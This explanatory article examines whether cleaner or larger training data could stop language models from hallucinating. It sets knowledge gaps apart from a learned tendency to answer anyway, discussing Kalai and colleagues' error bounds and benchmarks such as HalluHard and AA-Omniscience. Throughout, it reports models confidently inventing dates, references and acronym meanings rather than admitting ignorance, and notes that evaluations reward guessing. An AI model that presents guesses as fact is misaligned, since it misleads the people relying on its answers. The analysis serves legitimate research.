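# Can better training data alone stop language models from hallucinating? Missing knowledge and the learned tendency to answer anyway

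## What the dispute is about: missing facts, answering anyway, and two meanings of better data

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and all of them sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods as fluently as truths. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know.

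One common view is that language models hallucinate because their training data leaves facts out or gets them wrong. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), for instance, Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia University's business school, attributes hallucinations partly to training text that is not entirely accurate and doesn't label which statements are correct. On this view, better data should fix the problem. The opposing view is that missing facts explain only half of what happened with PGGB. A person who has never seen the abbreviation can say so, and a model that lacks the answer produces a falsehood only if it answers anyway. On this second view, the model learns to do that separately from learning facts, so adding more facts will not stop it.

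### How a model comes by its answers

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers, human preferences or rewards, which turns it into an assistant. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Parametric knowledge is the set of facts a model can produce from its weights, without looking anything up. A knowledge gap is a question whose answer is not among those facts. A web search can supply the answer when a user asks, but it doesn't change the weights, so it is a different remedy from better training data.

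Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies to a question with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. Real replies can be harder to sort. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that has two facts about diplomatic talks, that countries A and B were negotiating and that A wanted a trade agreement, but does not have the outcome. The model could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%, which is a hallucination. It could say only that it has no information about the outcome, or it could report the talks and add that it does not know how they ended. It could also say it is uncertain about everything, which avoids inventing an outcome but disclaims the facts it has.

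Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance. A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. A model with no information about someone's birthday could be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a 1 in 365 chance, but if it then named one of those dates, it would almost certainly be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that pretraining tends to produce calibrated base models and that errors follow from this. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and note that post-training may make a model less calibrated.

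### The dispute over the word

A hallucination here means a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as true, which is close to OpenAI's wording. Definitions vary, however. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) extends the term to answers that are unsupported or unverifiable. Another common definition, which Kalai and colleagues mention in the 2025 preprint, covers any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. The choice of definition affects what better data can fix. If a model repeats a myth from its training data, the statement is false, but it isn't a hallucination under the grounding definition because the myth is in the data. A lucky guess at a birthday is a hallucination under that definition even though it is true. Removing myths from the training data therefore reduces false statements, but may not reduce ungrounded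 ones at all.

Some falsehoods have little to do with facts about the world. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it replied "2" or "3". Researchers classify this as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the user's prompt, and adding more facts to the training data would not have prevented it. The dispute over data mostly concerns extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality.

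*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, makes a more radical proposal. It starts from the observation that anyone who judges an answer assumes a reference source of truth, a view of what the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call the reply a hallucination, but one who tests general knowledge would not. The paper reserves the word for an inaccurate internal picture of the world. It separately classifies cases in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but answers confidently because of its training or prompt.

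They argue against the view that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem. They imagine an agent that operates a web page but whose internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will say it is unsure how to finish the task, which avoids a false statement, but the task still fails. This is a fair point about usefulness, and it shows why abstention cannot replace knowledge. However, the proposed distinction is hard to apply. Under their formal definition, an output hallucinates as soon as it contains one claim that is false under the reference, so an invented birthday counts whatever produced it. Nobody can tell from the date alone whether the model had a wrong picture or simply answered without one. A dispute about causes needs a definition that leaves the cause open, such as the broader one of a plausible falsehood presented as true.

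### Two things that "better data" can mean

Factual data is training text that supplies more, cleaner or better-balanced facts about the world, such as more medical textbooks, a corpus without hoaxes, or more text about countries that get little coverage on the web. Data about the model's limits consists of training examples that show when a particular model should answer and when it should say "I don't know". An example that answers "I don't know" to a question about an obscure composer's birthplace is right only if the model lacks that fact, so nobody can write such examples well without first finding out which facts the model has learned.

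The claim that better data alone can stop hallucination therefore depends on what "better data" means. If it means factual data, the claim implies that false answers will disappear once the corpus is complete and clean enough. If it also includes data about the model's limits, the claim implies that the model has to learn something besides facts about the world. It then remains open how far these lessons carry over to new questions and how many good answers are lost as a result. The argument below challenges the factual reading. Liu and colleagues, who reject the calibration view of hallucination, similarly distinguish better world models from abstention training as remedies.

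A 2026 analysis by Kalai and colleagues rejects the conjecture, which they call natural, that cleaning the corpus and adding many examples of "I don't know" would resolve most hallucinations. Their mathematical lower bounds on errors apply even to large, finite, error-free training sets with many such abstentions. When someone writes "I don't know" in the training data, they are describing their own ignorance, which may not match the model's. The analysis covers calibrated models as they come out of pretraining, so post-training could still do better.

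### The argument in five premises

1. A false answer to a question outside the model's knowledge needs a missing fact and a model that answers anyway.
2. Some false answers come although the model holds the fact.
3. The guessing tendency, meaning how often a model answers when it lacks the answer, can vary while knowledge stays fixed.
4. Adding true facts does not by itself lower that tendency.
5. No corpus holds every fact that people will ask about.

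The conclusion is that factual data reduces hallucination without ending it. Any model will still lack some facts and still tend to answer anyway, so it will produce falsehoods. It will also make errors on facts it holds.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it assumes that answering and abstaining are real alternatives for a model that lacks a fact. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal to OpenAI's account, denies that a transformer (the network design behind current language models) has any internal state that corresponds to ignorance. It describes abstention as only a learned phrase that certain contexts trigger. Measurements by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, count against the claim that no such internal state exists. They took ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and, before the first word of each reply, compared the model's strongest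 candidate for starting an answer with its strongest candidate for starting an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

So the models had some usable signal that a question couldn't be answered, and they often answered anyway. Not all the test questions involved missing knowledge in the strict sense, since some had no definitive answer and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. The result also doesn't show that abstention is more than a learned pattern, but the argument requires only that abstention can track ignorance, and a learned pattern can do that.

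The clearest evidence for premise 3 comes from an experiment that changed the instructions but not the models. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark and stated in each prompt how much credit an abstention would earn. The models abstained more as the credit rose, although their weights, and therefore their parametric knowledge, stayed the same.

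Comparisons between models also show that two models can succeed about equally often but differ widely in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe people, works and organisations drawn at random from Wikidata. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the right entity in 38.80% of cases. Llama abstained on 31.20% of the questions and described the wrong thing on 30.00%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.53% and described the wrong thing on 58.67%. In OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest.

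*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference. Models answered 6,000 specialist questions without web search or other tools, and were told that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. That is about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions from Grok 4 and 49 from GPT-5.

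The gap has widened among current models. On the October 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) is 46, which implies about 22% wrong answers and a hallucination rate near 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini got fewer questions right but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because frequent guessing produces some correct answers by luck and a cautious model may not give answers it could have got right, but these effects would have to be very large to explain the differences.

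None of this settles premise 4, on which the argument depends most. Models on a leaderboard differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how one model's guessing changes when its developer adds facts and changes nothing else. Claude Fable 5.1 does show that a model can have a great deal of knowledge and still have a strong tendency to guess. Premise 5 is the least controversial. Kalai and colleagues point to birthdays that no public source lists, and they prove a lower bound on a base model's rate of false answers, based on the share of facts that occur only once in its training data. People will also ask about events that happen after training ends.

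### The bookkeeping

A small formula can illustrate how the parts combine. Its numbers are invented, and none of the papers above uses the formula.

wrong share = (1 − K) × G × (1 − p) + K × s

K is the share of questions whose answers the model holds, G is its tendency to guess, p is the chance that a guess is right, and s is the error rate on facts the model holds. The first term covers wrong guesses on questions whose answers the model lacks, and the second covers errors on facts it holds. For simplicity, the formula leaves out cases where the model abstains on a question it can answer.

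The baseline example uses K = 0.6, G = 0.9, p = 0.1 and s = 0.05. Gaps contribute 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 and slips contribute 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so 35.4% of all answers are wrong. The table changes one quantity at a time from this baseline.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.6, G = 0.9 | 60.6% | 35.4% | 4.0% | about 90% |
| K = 0.8, G = 0.9 (more facts) | 77.8% | 20.2% | 2.0% | about 91% |
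| K = 0.6, G = 0.2 (less guessing) | 57.8% | 10.2% | 32.0% | about 24% |

Adding facts helps a lot, with 15 fewer wrong answers and 17 more right ones per 100 questions. The hallucination rate hardly changes, because the model still guesses as often when it lacks a fact. Reducing guessing removes more wrong answers than adding facts does, but it adds no knowledge. It also lowers accuracy by almost three points, because the model loses the guesses that happened to be right, and it leaves a third of the questions unanswered. Which change is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

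The rate also includes wrong answers on facts the model knows, which is why a guessing tendency of 20% gives a rate of 24%. A benchmark records only that an answer was wrong, so we can't use its results to separate these slips from guesses.

The formula also treats K and G as independent, but changing one may change the other. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can say that it does not know, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate its confidence. Some new knowledge in a field could therefore increase guessing in that field, which could cancel the benefit of knowing more. In the formula, a cautious model with K = 0.6 and G = 0.2 is wrong 10.2% of the time, and if extra facts raised K to 0.8 but also raised G to about 0.34, it would be wrong just as often. Wider knowledge could also reduce guessing by making gaps easier to recognise, in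 which case premise 4 would be too pessimistic.

### Three questions that separate the causes

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with the words "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. The model lacked the fact and answered anyway, although the prompt asked for a date only if it knew. The changing dates fit what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as confabulation, in which a model without enough knowledge gives incompatible answers to the same query. Adding Kalai's birthday to the training data would correct this answer but not answers about other strangers' birthdays. The prompt also specifies a format for the date but none for abstaining, so part of the error may come from a readiness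 to satisfy the request as worded, which some researchers call over-compliance.

Suppose someone asks for the usual adult dose of a drug with an invented name. There is no missing fact to add to the training data, because the drug has no dose. A complete register of medicines would help only if the model treated a name's absence from the register as a reason not to answer, which would be a change in when the model answers. Absence is also weak evidence that a drug doesn't exist, since regulators approve new drugs after training ends. The best reply is that the model knows of no medicine by that name.

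A refusal of this sort can still include hallucinations. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and reviews 64 replies in which models abstained. In 35.9% of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 17.2% of all 64 contained false or invented information. A single number for the guessing tendency does not capture these errors.

Suppose a model names the right author when asked who wrote a certain novel, but the wrong novel when asked what that author wrote. The fact is in the weights in some form, so this error belongs to the formula's second term, K × s, and teaching the model to abstain in knowledge gaps would not target it. Factual data might still help if it stated the same fact in many different ways. The case also casts doubt on the idea that a model either holds a fact or does not. Anyone who sees only the wrong answer will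 take it for a knowledge gap, and would have to ask the question another way to find out that the model could have got it right.

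## What more and cleaner facts can fix, and where they stop

Good evidence supports the view that hallucination is mainly a data problem. Current models make few factual errors on subjects that the web covers thoroughly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can reach error rates of about 1% without searching the web on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics. On Fan and colleagues' own test, which leans towards thinly documented subjects, the figure for GPT-5 is about 72%. The two tests also differ in format, but one would expect a gap of that size if models mostly make errors on subjects that their training data barely covers.

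Cleaner data helps too. Base models repeat some of the myths and mistakes in their corpus, and Kalai and colleagues list this as a cause of error under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". They add that post-training already removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Removing false statements from the corpus is easier than adding true ones, which help only if the model retains them. Retention depends on how often a statement occurs and how large the model is.

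### How often a model has to see a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues took questions from collections such as TriviaQA and counted the pretraining documents that mention the same people, places or things as each question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters (weights) answered more accurately when there were more such documents. The paper reports a causal link as well as a correlation, which matters because famous facts might be easier for other reasons. It also estimates that models would have to grow by "many orders of magnitude" to do well on questions with little support in the data.

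Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some of the topics have millions of published works and others have fewer than 50. An automated checker looked each reference up and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the record. A matching field adds to the score and a contradicted field subtracts from it, so a reference with everything right except the year, and no identifier, scores 0.6 out of 1. The formula for the average score is

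quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as an estimate of how much the training data covers it. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues fitted the constants α, β and γ to results from 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for every word. Size and topic coverage together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

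Because the relationship is logarithmic, adding text is a slow way to fix rare facts. In the middle of the curve, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.22 higher (the slope within Meta's Llama family), while a topic with ten times as many works gains only about 0.08, and the next 0.08 takes another tenfold increase. The second slope doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, though. A topic with a million works offers a million possible right answers and a topic with 40 works offers 40, so S measures how many facts there are as well as how often each one recurs, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The document counts in the 2022 study come closer to measuring the effect of repeating a given fact.

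Smith and colleagues propose that a network has to store more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere. The model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. Repeating the fact strengthens the signal, and a larger network reduces the interference because it has more room. The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Smith and colleagues also cite an estimate that networks hold roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give a model with 8 billion parameters room for about two gigabytes of facts. If that is right, a small model will lack many facts that its corpus contains. Adding text is further complicated by earlier work they cite, which found that frequent facts can suppress the recall of related rare ones.

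A model can also forget facts during pretraining, so a corpus can contain a fact that the finished model has lost. *LMEnt* (2025) compared what a model could recall at points 20,000 training steps apart. The model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout pretraining, and it learned the highest percentage of facts in the last interval.

Smith and colleagues' counts also bear on the tendency to answer anyway. The models delivered 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested and refused only once across 912 combinations of model and topic, even though quality dropped on obscure topics. Because the prompt demanded ten references and forbade any commentary, the counts don't measure how the models behave when they can abstain. They do show that when a request leaves no room for "I don't know", poor recall leads to worse references and almost no refusals.

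### Larger and newer models on HalluHard

HalluHard has 950 starting questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to support its factual claims with citations. An automated judge samples up to five claims from each reply, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge instead checks whole replies for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl` in the Python library pandas.

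A true statement with the wrong source counts against a model here, so the scores overstate how often models are wrong about the world. They are also shares of claims or replies, which makes them a different quantity from AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. These are the percentages for OpenAI's models without web search:

| | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
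| Legal | 77.3 | 52.8 | 46.4 | 33.5 |
| Research | 96.9 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 75.3 |
| Medical | 95.3 | 92.8 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Coding | 71.0 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Average | 85.1 | 71.8 | 58.8 | 53.8 |

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models show the same pattern, with scores of 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus, the most capable of the three. These scores, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, don't cover models released since.

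Hallucination rates fall by more than 30 points from the weakest OpenAI model to the strongest, but size, data and training all change together, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the fall is due to data. Part of it comes from step-by-step reasoning rather than better facts. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Thinking are the same model with reasoning switched off or on, and its rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting. Reasoning doesn't help every model, though. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions scored almost the same (76.8% and 75.8%). The multi-turn format also adds errors. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their earlier mistakes.

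The gains are also uneven. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the hallucination scores for law and coding roughly halved, while about three quarters of the claims on research and medicine still failed. Fan and colleagues drew half of their research questions from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and Smith and colleagues' formula would predict errors on such questions.

### Why error-free data still leaves errors

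These measurements don't show whether a large enough and clean enough corpus would eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues address this question in the pretraining half of their argument. They start by assuming that the corpus contains no errors, which is the most favourable assumption for the view that better data is enough.

Every plausible text belongs either to a set V of valid texts or to a set E of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. Training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The base model learns its own distribution p̂ by fitting a finite sample from p. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is an error.

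The central idea is to compare writing with marking. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts drawn from p and the other half are errors picked at random from E. For each item, the task is to decide whether it is valid. A language model can take this quiz with no extra training, because it assigns a probability to every text: the rule is to accept a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues then prove that

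err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those same texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof has two cases, one for each way of failing the quiz. In the first, the rule accepts an error. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the quiz. In the second, the rule rejects a valid text because the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must generate such low-probability texts, taken together, about as often as they occur in the training distribution. At most |V| of them are valid, so these valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, which is only a small part of that total,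 and errors must make up the rest.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model assigned too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor would lower its training loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has no such gap.

Suppose, for example, that the training distribution always gives a certain person's date of birth, but the finite corpus leaves it out. There are 364 wrong dates, so |E| = 364, and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| = 2. The table applies the formula to three models.

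| | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Gives each date a chance of 1 in 365 | 1/2 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 1/2 | 1 | none | 0 |

The second model gives every date a probability just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and gets half the quiz wrong. The third model also lacks the fact and gets the same half wrong, but it makes no errors when it writes. Its δ is 1 because it always abstains where the training text always answers. The bound therefore applies to a model that both lacks the fact and answers as often as its training text does, and these are the two parts of the first premise.

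### From one-off birthdays to a 20% error rate

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts a corpus is missing. If 20% of the statements in a large collection about birthdays concern people who appear only once, then when one statement is pulled out at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the collection doesn't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the collection never gave.

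The model can't infer those people's birthdays from other people's, so any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. A calibrated model still gives dates about as often as its training text does, so it errs on about 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of this result, called the singleton bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They stressed that neither the transformer design nor the quality of the data causes these errors. The later work adds prompts and the option to abstain.

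The exact statement has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. For a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. With ten thousand, the formula gives no useful bound. The figure of "at least 20%" therefore applies only to a very large corpus. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so for facts of this type the bound is close to the best a calibrated model can do.

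The bound uses facts that appear only once in the corpus to estimate how much the corpus lacks. It doesn't imply that models get those facts wrong, since a model could in principle memorise every one of them. The work on frequency suggests that in practice it may not, and its errors on those facts would then add to the errors the bound already counts. The 20% figure also depends on users asking about people in proportion to how often the corpus mentions them. Users who ask mainly about people outside public life would see a higher error rate.

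Better factual data does help, because the bound falls as coverage improves. Any large corpus repeats country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound effectively disappears. Models rarely get capitals wrong. A developer can make a model much more reliable about a closed set of facts by including every fact in the training data many times. This works less well for birthdays, because a larger corpus also adds new people, many of whom appear only once.

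### What the authors concede

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some language models would not err. A base model that exactly matched the true distribution of text would never err, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model that copied random documents from an error-free corpus would not err either, though it would be of little use. Nor would one that always said "I don't know". They also describe a system that anyone could build and that would not hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

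The theorem applies to base models that fit their training text well. It sets no minimum error rate for an assistant after post-training, and the authors reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that a developer who wants fewer errors should be willing to give up calibration in this technical sense. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument about the chatbots people use, because it doesn't show how much of the pressure to answer remains after post-training. Their argument about post-training rests instead on how tests reward guessing.

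The setting is also idealised. It assumes that each fact is written in only one way and that the corpus resembles question-and-answer dialogues, with the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic but expect real conditions to produce more errors. They report that later empirical work largely supports the link between facts that appear only once in the training data, calibration and hallucination.

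The singleton bound doesn't explain false scholarly references well. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate that other causes can raise. But the bound misses a large class of errors that Smith and colleagues' account of limited capacity and interference explains better.

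Some errors come from the form of the model, and no amount of training text would remove them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. If one sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another is the same but begins with "He", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and is wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. Current models no longer make this particular error because they use much more of the preceding text, not because they were trained on more examples of the phrase.

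### What no corpus contains

Even a model with unlimited memory would get questions that its training data can't answer. These questions fall into several groups that call for different remedies.

Events after training are the simplest case of missing knowledge. Pretraining text stops at a fixed date, and as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* points out, it also contains outdated information from before then. Outdated text is hard to clean because it may have been accurate when it was published. A fact-checker would have passed an article that correctly named a country's finance minister, and the article becomes misleading only when someone else takes office. Retraining brings a model up to date for a while.

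Private facts, such as most people's birthdays or what two friends said to each other last Tuesday, don't appear in public training data. A developer could collect more of them, but would have good reasons not to. However much a model is trained, it should abstain when asked about such facts unless the user supplies them.

Training data can include a page explaining that a famous hoax is a hoax, but it cannot list every name people might invent. As with the invented drug, a model can only judge such a name by its absence from the data, and models seem to do this fairly well when an item is wholly made up. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on made-up artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones, where a model has read just enough to attempt an answer.

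Other questions have answers that follow from known facts but are too hard to work out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a coded message, which a model may be unable to do even if the corpus explains the cipher perfectly. Accuracy on the full range of questions people ask will therefore stay below 100%, however large the corpus grows.

### Facts supplied from outside: web search

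Web search gets around several of these limits because it can find events that happened after training and obscure facts that appear too rarely for the model to retain. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved text made its accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents it had seen in pretraining. Search can now supply nearly all the missing knowledge for short questions with documented answers. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 Thinking with web search, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong.

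HalluHard is a harder test of the same remedy. These are the percentages of hallucinated claims or replies with and without search:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
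| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, and nearly all of the improvement came from research and medical questions, where the model's own recall was worst. Because search gave the model better information without changing its weights, this is strong evidence that missing facts cause a large share of the errors on obscure subjects. Claude's coding score got slightly worse with search, as did GPT-5.2 Thinking's legal score. Differences of two or three points could be chance, but search clearly did not help in those two cases.

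On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source didn't support the claim. With search, Claude's wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. Its unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a larger drop in points but a smaller one in proportion. Since 29.6% of its claims failed overall, almost all the remaining failures were claims the source didn't support. GPT-5.2 Thinking's wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

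Finding a paper is evidently easier than reporting its contents correctly. One reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so a model may have had the right title and abstract and filled in the details itself. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often, which probably explains some of the difference between them, since an encyclopedia entry is easier to open and summarise. The judge is another source of error, since in a check of more than 120 claims it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of verdicts about references but only 87.9% of verdicts about content.

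Better access to full texts would reduce these failures, which Fan and colleagues regard as more tractable than the shortage of knowledge about niche subjects, where new facts keep appearing. But even with better access, a search will sometimes find nothing reliable, as with an unlisted birthday, and the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues say search is no panacea because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess after a failed search.

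Some errors also occur when the source is easy to find. HalluHard's judge marked one claim as hallucinated that described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct in every detail, but the paper requires that the answers to its questions not change over time.

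## Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also get a fact wrong even when its weights contain the right answer. When researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the national animal of Greenland, it correctly answered "Polar bear". When they began the prompt with an instruction to be truthful and accurate, it incorrectly answered "Arctic fox". *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) collected thousands of such cases. More text about Greenland might not have helped, because the model could already give the right answer. How common these errors are depends on what counts as a model having learned a fact.

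### What it means to hold a fact

The simplest way to test whether a model can answer a question is to ask it once and mark the answer. This is weak evidence either way, since a model can guess correctly or get a question wrong that it can answer. Asking repeatedly gives more information. The software running a model either picks the most probable next piece of text each time (greedy decoding) or picks pieces at random according to their probabilities. With random picks, repeated answers show whether the model gets the question right always, sometimes or never. A stricter test also rewords or reverses the question.

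The most generous test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to predict whether a given answer is correct. The model doesn't have to produce the answer itself.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put several of these tests on one scale. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and score each answer with the test in question. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that test, is

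knowledge = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The question had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

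| How the test scores an answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes it | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

So the same model either mostly lacks this fact or knows it perfectly, depending on the test.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers call knowledge that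 shows up only inside the model "hidden knowledge."

 

Not all of this is knowledge in the ordinary sense. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and a classifier may pick up on hints other than the fact, such as a name that fits the question. A fact that the model never writes is also of no use to the person asking. This 9% are knowledge gaps if parametric knowledge means what a model can produce from its weights, but errors on known facts if it means whatever a probe can detect. The safest way to show that models get known facts wrong is to count a fact as known only if the model produces it reliably, as Simhi and colleagues did.

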